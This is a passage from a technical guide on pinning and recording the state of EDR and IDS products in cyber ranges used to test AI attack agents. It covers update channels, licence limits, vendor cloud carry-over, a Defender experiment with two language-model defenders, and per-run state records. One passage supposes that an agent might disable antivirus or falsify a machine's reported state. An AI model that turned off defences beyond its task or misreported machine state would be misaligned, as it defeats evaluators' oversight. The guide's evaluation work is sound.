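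The engine's version number doesn't identify the rules it has loaded. Each rule has an identifier and a revision number, so an operator can compare two sets rule by rule. Comparing hashes of the complete rule files shows more quickly whether anything has changed.

The engine may also run different rules from those the supplier published. Uber's open-source tool Aristotle v2 can turn rules on or off, rewrite their text and change their thresholds, which control how often a rule raises an alert. Two ranges that subscribe to the same feed but filter it differently run different defences, so the inventory needs a separate row for filter settings.

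The engine's address groups also affect which rules match. Most rules match traffic in one direction, typically between HOME_NET, the addresses the operator wants to protect, and EXTERNAL_NET, which often means all other addresses. If the operator includes the agent's starting machine in HOME_NET, a rule for attacks from EXTERNAL_NET won't match anything that machine sends. If the operator then gives the machine an outside address before the next campaign, many such rules could start to match, and the new model would look noisier than the old one.

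### Staged release

Vendors often send an update to a small share of machines first, watch for crashes and false alarms, and then send it to the rest. This limits the damage from a faulty update, but it also means two machines in the same range can have different content on the same day.

Microsoft releases its monthly Defender updates first to customers in the Beta channel, then to those in the Preview channel, and then gradually to the remaining machines, from 10% to 100%. It releases security intelligence updates through a similar cycle several times a day. If the operator hasn't chosen a channel, Microsoft assigns one, which may get updates early. Elastic also releases artifacts in stages by default. Since version 8.18, operators have been able to choose a "rapid" channel, which gets new artifacts immediately, or a "stable" channel, which waits until the staged release has finished.

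Mixed versions can be common even in a small range, such as the hypothetical network with a workstation, a file server and a domain controller. Suppose an update has reached 10% of all machines, and each machine's place in the queue is random and independent of the others. The chance that some of the three Windows machines have the update and others don't is 1 − 0.1³ − 0.9³, or about 27%. Once the update has reached half of all machines, the chance is 75%. Real queues may not be random, so the actual chances could differ.

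Mixed versions can make an agent look more skilful than it is. If the workstation has a new signature for a password-stealing tool and the file server doesn't, the agent may fail on the workstation and succeed on the server with the same file. Someone reading the log might credit the agent with finding a better target.

Staged release also affects testers who run several copies of a range at once, because some copies may receive an update before others. Runs of the same model then face different defences, and their results vary more than they would from chance alone. The operator should check the versions on every machine in every copy, because one machine's version is not a reliable guide to the rest.

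Even when the vendor offers an update to everyone at once, machines install it at different times. Elastic Defend checks for updates hourly, so one machine can be almost an hour behind another. That gap matters little in a two-day run but could last for all of a short one.

### An inventory to copy

The entries below describe how detection products normally update on machines with access to updates. An operator should add each machine's update channel and any delay, and replace entries that don't match local settings.

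| Product and component | How often it changes | Where it comes from | Version number that shows the change | Who decides when it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic Defend: program | When someone upgrades Elastic Agent | Elastic Agent package | Agent and Endpoint version on the machine | Operator |
| Elastic Defend: malware models | Monthly | Elastic's artifact server or a local copy | Manifest version | Elastic by default; operator can choose a channel or fix a date |
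| Elastic Defend: behaviour rules | Twice a month | Same server | Manifest version | Same |
| Elastic Defend: lists of wrongly flagged files | Most days, Monday to Thursday | Same server | Manifest version | Same |
| Elastic Defend: YARA rules, ransomware protection, general exceptions, event filters | As needed | Same server | Manifest version | Same |
| Elastic: supplied log-analysis rules | Irregularly | Elastic's rule packages, installed on the server | Version of each rule | Operator, apart from the upgrade fault in older versions |
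| Defender on Windows: security intelligence | Up to several times a day | Windows Update or a local update server | Security intelligence version | Microsoft; operator can choose a channel |
| Defender on Windows: engine | Monthly | Inside a security intelligence update | Engine version | Microsoft; operator can choose a separate channel |
| Defender on Windows: platform | Monthly | Package KB4052623 | Platform version | Microsoft; operator can choose a separate channel |
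| Defender on Windows: EDR sensor | Monthly with Windows before the 2026 change; independently after it | Package KB5005292 after the change | Version of MsSense.exe | Microsoft, subject to the operator's Windows Update settings |
| Falcon: sensor and Sensor Content | Every few weeks; June and December on the long-term track | CrowdStrike's cloud | Sensor version | Operator, by choosing N, N-1, N-2 or another track |
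| Falcon: separately delivered content | Whenever CrowdStrike releases it | CrowdStrike's cloud, including channel files | Not the sensor version; note file names, dates and hashes | CrowdStrike; operator can set a release ring and delay for each of four categories |
| Suricata or Snort: engine | When someone installs a new version | Software package | Engine version | Operator, or the machine's automatic package updates |
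| Suricata or Snort: rules | Often daily | Rule supplier's feed | Not the engine version; use rule revisions or a file hash | Supplier publishes; operator's download job installs |
| Suricata or Snort: filters, thresholds and address groups | When someone edits them | Operator's own files | None unless the operator adds one; use a file hash | Operator |

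## Check which updates may be refused

An operator who knows how each component updates can look for a way to stop the updates. Four different obstacles can get in the way, and people tend to confuse them when they object that the licence forbids stopping updates.

| Obstacle | Effect | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Licence clause on updates | The customer must install updates, or only agrees that the vendor may install them | Whether the clause places a duty on the customer |
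| Support policy | The vendor stops helping with versions beyond a certain age | Whether the old version still runs without help |
| Technical limit | An old version expires, or cannot use new detection content | The expiry date, and which program versions the content needs |
| End of a subscription or trial | The customer loses the right to use the product, or access to new rules | Whether the term covers every planned campaign |

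Refusing an update would breach the contract only if a duty in the first row applies. The standard terms described below contain few such duties, but a negotiated contract may differ.

### Licence clauses on updates

The licence for retail and preinstalled copies of Windows has the user agree to receive automatic updates without further notice, but it doesn't require the user to keep the machine online (Microsoft, 2024). A paragraph for Canada confirms that users there can stop updates by turning off internet access. Windows resumes checking for updates once the machine reconnects, so a range machine that goes online briefly to activate its licence could come back with different defences.

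Organisations with volume licences have separate terms. Under Microsoft's *Windows Desktop Operating System*, the customer authorises automatic updates on Windows 10 and 11 unless it has set the devices to prevent them "using supported methods". An operator with this licence may therefore refuse Windows updates, but should do so through Microsoft's own update settings rather than by deleting or altering system files.

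The same terms place Defender for Endpoint under *For Online Services*, where Microsoft reserves the right to download software updates to the customer's devices with or without notice. This clause doesn't oblige the customer to install them either. But an operator has little basis for objecting if an update arrives in the middle of a campaign, so the range needs a technical block on updates.

Microsoft decided in 2026 to deliver the EDR sensor separately from Windows, which makes it easier to refuse some updates and accept others. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026), organisations that deploy update packages manually should add the new package to their routine. An operator who leaves it out should be able to keep the old sensor and still install Windows security patches.

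CrowdStrike's general terms cover Falcon. Sections 1 to 14, which include the licence, restrictions and warranties, don't require customers to install updates. However, section 8.4 withdraws the warranty if the product fails because the customer didn't use an available update. A customer who skips an update may therefore lose a claim against CrowdStrike, but doesn't lose the licence for that reason alone. The product manuals might still require updates, and the licence covers use "in accordance with any applicable Documentation", so an operator should check them too.

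A licence for Humio, CrowdStrike's self-hosted log-analysis product, required customers to make commercially reasonable efforts to install updates as soon as reasonably practicable. That licence apparently dates from 2021, so an operator who uses Humio should check the current version. The Humio licence does not cover Falcon, which has separate terms.

Vendors can change their terms between campaigns. Under the *Master Subscription Agreement* of SentinelOne, an EDR vendor, customers accept new terms by continuing to use the product after the company posts them. CrowdStrike applies the same rule to people who use its Falcon sensor without another agreement with the company. Its general terms, however, require both parties' written consent to an amendment. Microsoft normally keeps the terms for an online service fixed during a subscription and applies the current ones at renewal. An operator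 should save a dated copy of the terms before each campaign and compare it with the previous copy.

### Support for old versions

When Microsoft's product documentation says that Defender Antivirus "requires monthly updates", it is describing what a customer must do to stay fully supported. Only the latest platform and engine versions receive security and critical fixes. The two versions before them get limited help, mainly with upgrading, and Microsoft doesn't support anything older.

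With monthly releases, that window lasts about three months. Microsoft released the August 2025 platform on 17 September 2025. By 17 November, two newer platforms had come out, and the next one would end support for the August version. An operator who keeps the same platform for a spring and an autumn campaign will therefore be running an unsupported version by autumn.

Running a product after its support ends isn't illegal for that reason alone. Microsoft's *For all Software*, its general terms for volume customers, disclaims liability for products used after their support period and leaves continued use at the customer's own risk. In a closed range the security risk is usually acceptable, since the machines hold no real data and the operator wants to see attacks succeed or fail. The practical risk is a crash or fault halfway through a campaign, because Microsoft may refuse to investigate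 it until the operator upgrades.

In one case, though, the end of support also ends a right to use the software. Someone who buys a computer with a Professional edition of Windows may downgrade to an earlier version only while Microsoft supports that version. An operator who builds an old workstation this way should check when support for the earlier version ends before planning a long series of tests.

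### When old versions expire or stop detecting new attacks

An old program may keep running but be unable to use new detection content. In a March 2024 notice, Microsoft (2024) said it was limiting support for old Defender engines because new security intelligence depends on logic in newer engines. Many new detections would not work on engines between six months and more than two years old, and newer platform versions might crash when combined with an old engine.

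This makes a partial freeze risky. Suppose an operator freezes the engine in January but lets security intelligence update until October. A tester who sees the October version could reasonably assume that the machine has October's detections, but the January engine cannot apply all of them. Another laboratory with the same security intelligence and a newer engine would be running a stronger defence. Freezing the program, engine and security intelligence together is safer.

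Some products have a built-in expiry date. For example, each version of Microsoft Defender for Endpoint on Linux expires after nine months. Expired versions still receive security intelligence, but they report a health problem and do not get later fixes and improvements. The operator can find the expiry date by running `mdatp health --field product_expiration`.

If a series of campaigns will run past that date, the operator should repeat a few simple attacks shortly before and after it, with the same content loaded, to see whether the product still raises the same alerts and blocks the same actions. Setting the machine's clock back might postpone the expiry, but Microsoft's terms for online services forbid customers from working around technical limitations, so the operator should ask Microsoft before trying this.

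Vendors can also limit how far back an operator may go when choosing content; Elastic, for example, offers only the past 18 months.

### When a subscription or trial ends

A frozen product may still become unusable when the operator's right to run it ends. When a customer's access to Defender for Endpoint ends, Microsoft requires the customer to uninstall the associated software and may disable it. CrowdStrike requires customers to remove Falcon software from all endpoints when the agreement ends, and it defines "endpoint" to include virtual machine images. On a plain reading, this covers snapshots too, so an operator can't keep a snapshot with Falcon installed, let the subscription lapse, and restore the snapshot a year later.

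The operator may also lose its own records. CrowdStrike deletes customer data at the end of the agreement, according to the retention period the customer bought. Anyone who may need the alerts from an old campaign should download them while the subscription is active.

Commercial Snort and Suricata rules are technically easier to keep, because the engine loads them from files on the operator's own machine. If the subscription lapses, the download job stops fetching new rules, but the engine can go on using the old ones. The operator still has to check whether the contract allows this, because a supplier might license each downloaded rule set permanently or only while the customer pays, and the files look the same in both cases.

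Trial licences are a poor basis for comparisons over time. With a 90-day trial, an operator who tests one model in March cannot test the next in September on the same licence. A second trial may also come with a new program version, which brings back the drift the operator wanted to avoid. CrowdStrike agrees the length of an evaluation with each customer, but either party can end it at any time by written notice, and only the customer's own employees may use the product. Microsoft forbids the use of evaluation copies of Windows after the evaluation period.

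An expired product can change which defences a machine runs. Under the retail licence, Windows turns on its own malware protection if another product is missing or has expired, and it may disable the other product to do so. If a trial of a third-party antivirus runs out between two campaigns, the second model could be tested against Microsoft Defender instead, and its score would provide little information about the product named in the test plan.

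### Keeping old content and sharing it

An operator may be allowed to run an old rule set but not to give it to another laboratory that wants to repeat the test. CrowdStrike forbids customers to distribute or transfer any part of its products to a third party. It defines its products to include updates, so the ban covers detection content as well as the sensor. A customer can archive a channel file, but sending it to a second laboratory would probably break the agreement, even if that laboratory had its own Falcon subscription.

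CrowdStrike allows contractors to use Falcon on a customer's behalf, provided they are bound by confidentiality and don't compete with CrowdStrike. A second laboratory could therefore work as a contractor inside the first one's range and check the procedure and the scoring. This would be a weaker test than an independent copy of the range, because any mistake in the original set-up would still be there.

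Two other CrowdStrike restrictions affect range tests more directly. The first limits use to the customer's "own internal information security purposes" and rules out use for anyone else's benefit. An institute that tests another company's AI model may not meet this condition, so it should get permission for the test as well as for the archive. CrowdStrike also forbids customers from publishing performance data about its products. Without permission, a tester might be unable to publish an AI agent's detection rate with the product's name and version, which readers need to compare results.

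Microsoft's rules depend on the licence. A user with a retail copy of Windows may make one backup copy and may not publish or lend the software. Microsoft generally lets volume customers store and run a prior version in place of the one they licensed, but this right excludes customers with upgrade subscriptions under the Microsoft Customer Agreement, one of the volume programmes. It is also unclear whether "prior version" covers an earlier monthly patch level or only an earlier release of Windows.

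A second laboratory that needs old Defender for Endpoint software should ask Microsoft, which allows customers to get updates only from itself or from authorised sources. Publishing results may also need approval, because volume customers must get Microsoft's written permission before they disclose benchmark results for its server products to a third party. A Windows domain controller in a range runs on one of these products, though testing an AI attacker may not count as benchmarking the server.

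If a vendor refuses to allow sharing, the first laboratory can usually give the second a list of version numbers and file hashes, unless a confidentiality clause prevents it. The second laboratory can then ask the vendor for the same files and check them against the hashes. Open-source rules mostly avoid this problem because their licences permit redistribution. An operator who expects others to repeat a test has good reason to include at least one detection product with open rules.

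### Questions for the vendor

A friendly email from a sales representative may not settle these points. CrowdStrike's general terms override earlier communications, and changing them takes the written consent of both parties. The operator should therefore ask for any permission to go into the contract or a signed amendment. Before the first campaign, the operator should put these questions to each vendor:

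1. Does the contract, or any documentation it refers to, require the customer to install updates? If so, which clause?
2. Which methods of blocking updates does the vendor support, and may the customer run the product on a network without internet access?
3. Does the chosen version expire? What happens to detection and blocking on that date?
4. Which engine or sensor versions does each release of detection content need?
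5. Can the licence run until the last planned campaign, with extra time for repeat tests?
6. After the subscription ends, may the customer keep and run the program, the downloaded content and any snapshots that contain them?
7. May the customer give archived content to another laboratory that has its own licence? If not, will the vendor supply the same version, and for how many years?
8. Does the licence permit tests in which an AI agent attacks the product, including an agent built by another company?
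9. May the customer publish the results with the product's name, its version numbers and the names of the rules that raised alerts?
10. How much notice will the vendor give before it changes any of these terms?

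## Handle vendor cloud services and history carried over between runs

Pinning a product to a named version keeps the program and detection content on each machine unchanged, but a commercial EDR product also relies on the vendor's servers to classify files that the local software can't, determine when to cut off a user or a machine, and store alerts from earlier attacks in the customer's account. The same attack can therefore have a different outcome two days later even if no file or setting on the range's machines has changed.

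### Nine days of attacks on one network

Prinos and Brush ran into this problem in May 2026 while comparing two language models as defenders, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, which specialises in security. Each model chose which of Defender's optional protections to turn on, and NodeZero then attacked the network to test the choice.

The range was an extended version of a public practice network called Game of Active Directory. It had seven Windows machines and one Linux machine, all in Microsoft's Azure cloud. They belonged to three domains, each with its own domain controller and accounts. NodeZero had to steal credentials in one domain to move into another.

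NodeZero ran 20 attacks over nine days, each usually lasting one to two hours. Four were baseline attacks, run before either model had turned anything on. Two trials, one per model, shared each baseline. The other 16 attacks tested the models' choices.

Prinos and Brush turned off cloud-delivered protection and file submission to Microsoft, but left Defender's automatic response at its default, full automation. According to Microsoft, Defender groups signals from many sources into one incident, identifies the accounts and machines the attacker controls, and cuts them off. One measure, user containment, stops a suspect account from reaching other machines, regardless of its privileges.

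The baseline attack produced 111 containment events on 18 May and 991 when rerun with the same settings on 20 May. New event types also appeared in that period, for blocked remote procedure calls (requests for another Windows machine to run a function) and blocked remote desktop sessions. Prinos and Brush concluded that Defender's automatic response had changed without any action by them.

The rules the models chose to turn on produced only 1.8% of the recorded blocks in Claude's trials and 0.7% in Foundation-Sec's, and automatic response produced the rest. The true shares for the rules may be higher, because Defender's hourly limit on reporting rule matches doesn't apply to containment events. Even so, if an operator had held only the rules constant, most of the recorded blocking could still have changed.

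### What a containment event counts

Microsoft explains that containment events record actions that Defender blocked because a user was already contained, not the decision to contain the user. Nine times as many events therefore doesn't mean that the defence was nine times as strong.

Suppose an attacker makes ten connection attempts a minute with one account. If Defender contains the account 11 minutes before the attack ends, it logs 110 events. If it contains the account 99 minutes before, it logs 990. Defender makes one decision in each case, and the counts differ only because of its timing. An attacker that retries failed connections more often would also raise the count.

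The count in these experiments depended heavily on one account. In the attacks after the baselines, Defender contained essentially only robb.stark, the account NodeZero used for its first foothold. It didn't contain the administrator accounts that NodeZero also used. NodeZero varies the order of its steps, its timing and its reuse of credentials between attacks, so it may have used robb.stark more in some attacks than in others.

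The number of containment events was also a poor guide to how much Defender prevented overall. Prinos and Brush matched NodeZero's actions with Defender's records and found that Defender prevented something in 2.6% of events in the baseline with 991 containment events, and in 2.9% of events in a later baseline with only two.

A tester should therefore report when Defender contained each account and, separately, how many attempts it then blocked. Defender's `DisruptionAndResponseEvents` table lists automatic actions across the whole organisation. The attacker's log is a useful check on Defender's records, which can miss a block. NodeZero logged 15 actions in which it delivered a file but something stopped the file from running. Two of these had no matching block in the Defender records that Prinos and Brush searched.

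### Vendor changes, old alerts and variation in the attack

After the second pair of trials, Prinos and Brush began a full clean-up between attacks. They resolved old alerts, released isolated machines and reset the machines' risk scores. The table gives the number of containment events in each baseline attack and in the last attack of each trial.

| Pair | Full clean-up between attacks | Baseline | Last attack, Claude's settings | Last attack, Foundation-Sec's settings |
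|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 991 | 305 | 303 |
| 2 | No | 111 | 387 | 86 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | Yes | 71 | 34 | 924 |

Prinos and Brush attribute the much lower baselines in Pairs 3 and 4 to the clean-up. That explanation weakens their other conclusion, because if old alerts could raise the count by hundreds, they may also have caused the rise from 111 to 991.

The order of those two attacks is also uncertain. The study's text dates the 111 events to 18 May and the 991 to 20 May, but the results list 991 under Pair 1 and 111 under Pair 2. A build-up of alerts could easily explain a rise from 111 to 991, but not a fall from 991 to 111, which is what happened if the pairs ran in numerical order.

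Old alerts can't easily explain the last row either. In Pair 4, Foundation-Sec's only decision was to leave one protection disabled, which was already the default. The settings were therefore effectively the same as in the baseline, and the clean-up was in use, yet the count rose from 71 to 924. Defender may have changed between the two attacks, or NodeZero may have taken a different route.

The clean-up may also have left a user contained. Prinos and Brush could resolve alerts and release machines automatically, but they had to release contained users by hand in Defender's web portal. If they missed this step once, Defender could have blocked robb.stark from the start of the next attack and logged hundreds of events.

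The new event types are better evidence of a vendor change, because a backlog of alerts wouldn't create a new type of event. But they could also have appeared because a contained account tried a remote procedure call or a remote desktop session for the first time. A change within nine days is plausible, since Microsoft says it engineers its detection models continuously and deploys them in stages, with no single fixed release.

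Separating these explanations would take more repeats. Several attacks on one day, each after a full clean-up, would show how much the results vary because of the attacker. A second set without clean-up would show the effect of old alerts. If the results after a clean-up were clearly different weeks later, a vendor change would be the most likely cause, provided the attacker's software had stayed the same. Prinos and Brush used the same NodeZero template throughout, but a template doesn't necessarily fix the version of the software that runs it. They also both work for NodeZero's maker, so a repeat by an independent group with another attacker would be useful.

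The experiment shows that a single baseline attack is a poor reference point, because the count ranged from 2 to 991 with no deliberate change in settings.

### Clear the customer account between runs

Many operators restore every machine from a snapshot (a stored copy of the machine) before each run. This removes the agent's files and undoes its changes to the machines, but it does not reset the data in the vendor's cloud service. If Defender has disabled an account on a domain controller, restoring that controller re-enables the account. But the incident stays open in Defender, which may treat the next run's first alerts as part of the same attack. If the range copies its accounts to Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service, Defender can disable them there too, and restoring a snapshot has no effect there.

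For Defender, a reset between runs could go as follows:

1. Stop the agent and restore the machines, so that no leftover program raises new alerts during the clean-up.
2. Save the alerts and the list of automatic actions, then resolve all open alerts and incidents.
3. Release isolated machines and contained users, and enable any accounts that Defender has disabled.
4. Check that the releases have worked. On the Activities tab of each incident, Microsoft provides a "Policy status" column, where "Active" means that Defender is still enforcing the measure and "Inactive" means that it has ended. "No status" may mean that the action is still in progress, so the operator should check again later.
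5. Check that every machine's risk score has returned to its starting level. The control software that Prinos and Brush used only gave a warning if a score was high or old alerts remained. A range that compares models should refuse to start the run.

If several copies of a range run at once under one vendor account, alerts from one run may affect the response to another. The risk is greater if the copies are clones, because their users and machines may have the same names and identifiers. Giving each copy its own vendor account avoids this, though it may require more subscriptions.

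Some history may survive even a careful reset. Resolving an alert closes it but doesn't necessarily delete it, and a product that learns what is normal on a network may keep what it learned from earlier attacks. Using a new vendor account for each campaign removes more of this history, but the account also lacks the history a real company's would have. It starts with the vendor's current default settings, which may differ from those used in the last campaign, so the operator should copy the old settings across and compare them with the new account's before the first run.

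Neither method undoes changes to models that the vendor uses for all its customers. The vendor may even have trained those models on data from the range's earlier campaigns.

### How one campaign can train the next campaign's defences

Suppose model A writes a new password-stealing tool during a spring campaign. Defender can't classify the file, so it sends a copy to Microsoft, whose analysts or software identify it as malicious. By autumn, every up-to-date copy of Defender may have a signature for it. If model B then writes a similar tool, Defender may block it, and model B would then score lower partly because model A was tested first.

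According to How-To Geek's *How to Stop Windows 10's Antivirus From Sending Files to Microsoft*, submitted files help Microsoft write new virus definitions, which can block the same file the next time it appears. It isn't known how often files from cyber ranges lead to new signatures. The risk is greatest for a tool that the tester supplies unchanged in every campaign, because even a signature for that exact file will match it. A new tool from another model may be different enough not to match.

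Defender doesn't upload every file it scans. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) describes it as relatively rare for the local software to need the cloud's help, and rarer still for the cloud service to need the file itself. But a tool that an agent has just written is the kind of unfamiliar file the service may request.

By default, Defender sends what Microsoft calls "safe samples" without asking the user. These are files unlikely to contain personal data. They include .exe, .dll and .bat files, so they cover most Windows attack tools.

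Turning off sample submission doesn't stop all uploads, because Defender has several separate routes.

| Route | What leaves the range | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud protection | Details such as the file's hash, name and size, the program that started it, and its network connections | Turn off cloud protection with `Set-MpPreference -MAPSReporting Disabled` |
| Automatic sample submission | The file, if its details don't settle the question | `Set-MpPreference -SubmitSamplesConsent NeverSend` on Windows; "None" on Linux |
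| File content analysis | Suspicious files with listed extensions, during an automated investigation | Turn off the feature in the Defender portal |
| Memory content analysis | The contents of a program's memory | Turn off its separate switch in the portal |
| EDR sample collection | Files that someone requests through the portal | Turn off the setting for each machine; it is on by default |

Microsoft's *Manage automation file uploads* gives an example in which an operator adds "exe" and "bat" to the list of extensions, and Defender then uploads files of those types during automated investigations. The memory switch is easy to miss because Microsoft's *Manage automation upload and folder settings* covers it separately from file uploads. Prinos and Brush turned off sample submission but left automated investigation on, so their range may still have uploaded files this way.

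An operator can also turn on uploads by following a standard security baseline. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint (MDE) must enable File Content Analysis* (2025) lists one such requirement from a US military configuration guide. The requirement makes sense for a real network, but in a range it can give the vendor copies of the tools under test.

The commands in the table may have no effect if tamper protection is on, because Defender then ignores changes to protected settings. An operator can use troubleshooting mode to change them temporarily, but Microsoft warns that the old settings return when the mode ends, which could turn uploads back on partway through a long campaign. It is safer to change the central policy that controls the machines, then check the settings on each machine before and after every run.

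Even with all these routes closed, a connected EDR sensor still reports what programs do, so an operator who stops the range's files from reaching the vendor can still send it a description of the attack. Microsoft trains its automatic response partly on such records of program activity and on its customers' past incidents.

### Disable, reset or alternate

The most stable choice is to disable the cloud features. For Defender, this means turning off automatic response as well as cloud protection, since automatic response was what varied in Prinos and Brush's experiments. The simplest way to turn off automatic response is to open a support case asking Microsoft to opt the whole account out, as described in Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*. Alerts then still appear, but Defender takes no automatic action. An operator can also exclude named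 users, IP addresses or groups of machines.

The right level for a group of machines is "No automated response". According to Microsoft, the "Semi" levels still let automatic attack disruption act without a person's approval. Putting the antivirus into passive mode doesn't stop attack disruption either. The account should also exclude the range from managed response, a service in which Microsoft's staff can isolate machines and quarantine files for the customer (*Understanding managed response*).

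Disabling cloud protection means the agent faces a weaker product than most customers use. Defender loses emergency signatures that can arrive within minutes, and "block at first sight", which can hold a new file until the cloud service has classified it. Some rules that restrict unfamiliar programs no longer work fully. Microsoft also lists tamper protection among the features that depend on the cloud, so an agent with administrator rights may find it easier to turn off the antivirus. A report on such a range should list the disabled features beside the score, because a success there doesn't show that the agent could beat the full product.

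Cutting off all internet access stops the remaining uploads and cloud decisions, but an EDR product that analyses events on the vendor's servers may then raise few or no alerts. This could suit a range that measures only how local antivirus software limits the number of completed steps, but it would be a poor way to measure time to first alert.

Keeping the cloud services on and resetting the account between runs makes the test more realistic and prevents most carry-over, but it adds work and a delay before each run. It doesn't make a spring campaign comparable with an autumn one, because the vendor may have changed its models in between. Resetting alone is therefore best for repeated runs of one AI model within a short campaign.

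If the tester still has access to both models, the third choice is to leave the cloud services on and alternate runs between the models, so that a vendor change is likely to affect both. The operator still has to reset the account after each run, or model A's alerts could trigger a block against model B. Uploads should stay off, because a reset can't take back a file the vendor has already received.

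Alternating the models requires many extra runs. If each run took 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median on AISI's hardened range, 12 runs of each of two models would take about 43 days on one copy of the range. The cloud services could change several times in that period, but each model would have some runs before and after most changes.

It also requires the older model to remain available, and its developer may withdraw it. A laboratory that expects to compare today's model with one released next year can therefore run two sets of tests. One keeps the cloud services on and alternates between the models available now. The other disables the cloud services and pins everything on the local machines, so that the laboratory can restore the same defence to test next year's model, as long as the licence and the software still allow it.

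## Record the product state of every run

A laboratory that pins its products and clears old alerts between runs still has to check that both measures worked. It can do this with a state record, a file that a program writes for every machine before and after each run. Anyone comparing two runs a year later can then check these files, which is safer than relying on a description such as "Defender, fully updated".

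### What the record contains

The table shows a filled-in record for a file server in an invented eight-machine range, just before the seventh run of a campaign. The platform, engine and security intelligence versions are those Microsoft lists for April 2026. The other values are made up.

| Field | Value on the file server | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Run, machine, time of reading | Run 7, FS01, 2026-05-06 08:52 UTC | Collection program |
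| Clock | 0.2 seconds behind the range's time server | `w32tm /stripchart` |
| Operating-system build | Windows Server 2022, 20348.5020 | `CurrentBuild` and `UBR` in the registry |
| Program | Platform 4.18.26040.7; EDR sensor 10.8830.1 | `Get-MpComputerStatus`; file version of MsSense.exe |
| Engine | 1.1.26040.8 | `Get-MpComputerStatus` |
| Detection content | 1.451.6.0; hash 9f2c…e41a | `Get-MpComputerStatus`; `Get-FileHash` on the content files |
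| Content date and last update | 2026-04-29; installed 2026-04-30 07:15 UTC | Vendor's release page; Defender's event log |
| Enabled rules and their modes | LSASS protection blocks; all other optional rules off | `Get-MpPreference` |
| Exclusions | C:\RangeTools | `Get-MpPreference`, run as administrator |
| Exported policy | policy-v3.json; hash 41be…77d0 | Management portal |
| Cloud settings | Cloud protection, file uploads and automatic response off | `Get-MpPreference`; portal |
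| Vendor account | range-account-02; no open alerts or contained users | Portal |
| AI defender | None | Range configuration |

The record should include a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, because files can change while the version number stays the same. It should also list scan exclusions, because an agent that happens to copy its tool into an excluded folder may escape a scan that would have caught the tool elsewhere.

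The operator needs accurate clocks to tell whether an update came before or after one of the agent's actions. If the file server's clock is ten minutes slow, its log can show an update as earlier than a blocked command when the update actually came later.

If two runs have matching records for every machine and the cloud services were off, the AI very probably faced the same defences in both. With the cloud services on, a match is weaker evidence because the records can't capture changes on the vendor's servers.

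### Query the products

For Microsoft Defender, most of the version numbers come from one PowerShell command:

```
Get-MpComputerStatus | Select-Object AMEngineVersion, AMProductVersion,
  AMRunningMode, AntivirusSignatureVersion, AntivirusSignatureLastUpdated
```

Microsoft's *Get-MpComputerStatus* gives sample output from June 2024, abridged here:

```
AMEngineVersion               : 1.1.24050.5
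AMProductVersion              : 4.18.24050.7
AMRunningMode                 : Normal
AntivirusSignatureVersion     : 1.413.102.0
AntivirusSignatureLastUpdated : 6/4/2024 8:06:27 AM
```

The date is in American order and has no time zone, so the collection program should convert it to a standard format in UTC. The full output also includes the signatures' age in days, which the comparison should ignore because it rises even when nothing updates.

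`Get-MpComputerStatus` accepts a `-CimSession` option for querying other machines. IBM suggests `Invoke-Command -ComputerName RemotePC { Get-MpComputerStatus }` as an alternative, and warns that the command may return nothing if another antivirus product has disabled Defender. A comparison program could treat two empty readings as a match, so it should count any empty reading as a failure.

Microsoft's *Defender* lists the related commands. `Get-MpPreference` returns the settings and `Get-MpThreatDetection` the malware that Defender has detected on the machine. None of these commands gives the version of the EDR sensor, which the collection program can read from the sensor's own file:

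```
$s = Get-CimInstance Win32_Service -Filter "Name='Sense'"
(Get-Item $s.PathName.Trim('"')).VersionInfo.FileVersion
```

Elastic Defend sends its state to the log store, where the operator can look up the latest policy-response record for a machine:

```
GET metrics-endpoint.policy-*/_search
{ "size": 1,
  "sort": [{ "@timestamp": "desc" }],
  "query": { "term": { "host.name": "fs01" } },
  "_source": ["@timestamp", "agent.version", "Endpoint.policy.applied"] }
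```

An abridged answer, with illustrative values, looks like this:

```
"@timestamp": "2025-02-25T08:41:10Z",
"agent": { "version": "8.16.5" },
"Endpoint": { "policy": { "applied": {
  "name": "range-frozen", "version": "4", "status": "success",
  "artifacts": {
    "global": { "version": "1.0.1381", "identifiers": [
      { "name": "endpointpe-v4-model", "sha256": "7a90…c3" } ] },
    "user": { "version": "1.0.12" } } } } }
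```

The "global" part identifies Elastic's own content and includes a hash for each artifact. The "user" part covers the operator's additions, such as exceptions and trusted programs. The newest record may be days old if the machine has lost its connection, so the program should also check that the machine is still reporting. The operator must export the log-analysis rules separately.

For Suricata, the program should ask the running engine as well as hash the files:

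```
suricatasc -c version
suricatasc -c ruleset-stats
suricatasc -c ruleset-reload-time
sha256sum /var/lib/suricata/rules/suricata.rules
suricata --dump-config | sha256sum
```

Again with illustrative values:

```
{"message": "8.0.3 RELEASE", "return": "OK"}
{"message": [{"id": 0, "rules_loaded": 43817, "rules_failed": 12}], "return": "OK"}
{"message": [{"id": 0, "last_reload": "2026-05-06T08:30:04+0000"}], "return": "OK"}
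c81d…07f2  /var/lib/suricata/rules/suricata.rules
5e3a…b960  -
```

Here, 12 rules in the file failed to load. Another engine version might load them, so two ranges with identical rule files can still run different rules. The reload time matters because a download job can replace the file while Suricata keeps using the old rules in memory. If the file is newer than the last reload, its hash is for rules that aren't yet in use.

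Commands and field names can change between product versions. Before a campaign, the operator should change one setting on a test machine for each product and check that the record changes too.

### Compare the state before and after

1. Finish the reset, then read the state of every machine and save the records outside the range. Don't start the run if a reading fails or a machine differs from the campaign's first record.
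2. When the run ends, stop the agent and read every machine again. Do this before restoring the snapshots, which would erase the evidence.
3. Copy the update logs as well. Two readings can miss a change that the vendor made and reversed during the run. On Windows, Defender's operational log records a content update as event 2000, an engine update as event 2002 and a change of settings as event 5007.
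4. Let a program compare the two sets field by field, apart from values that always change, such as the time of reading. It should mark the run if anything else differs.
5. Find out who or what caused the difference.

Step 5 is needed because the agent can also change the defences. If it gains administrator rights and turns off the antivirus, the program will mark the run, but the run should still count because the attack caused the change. The agent could also falsify what a machine reports about itself, so for machines the agent controlled, the operator should check the second reading against the vendor's portal or a copy of the disk.

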